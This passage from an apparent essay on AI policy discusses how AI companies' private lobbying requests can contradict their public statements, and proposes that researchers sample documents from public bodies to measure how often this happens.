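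The known discrepancies can't show how often companies contradict themselves. OpenAI's white paper and Anthropic's draft became news because they differed from what the companies' leaders had said in public. A private letter that matched a company's speeches would not have been news. To estimate how common contradictions are, researchers would need a random sample of private requests.

Researchers could get part of that sample from public bodies. The European Commission and American federal agencies have to answer requests for documents, and California's committees hold companies' letters on every bill they hear. Researchers could choose meetings and bills at random, get the documents, and compare what each company asked for with its public statements at the time. Congress is exempt from the federal freedom of information law, so the sample would miss the negotiations over preemption, which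 matter most to the companies.
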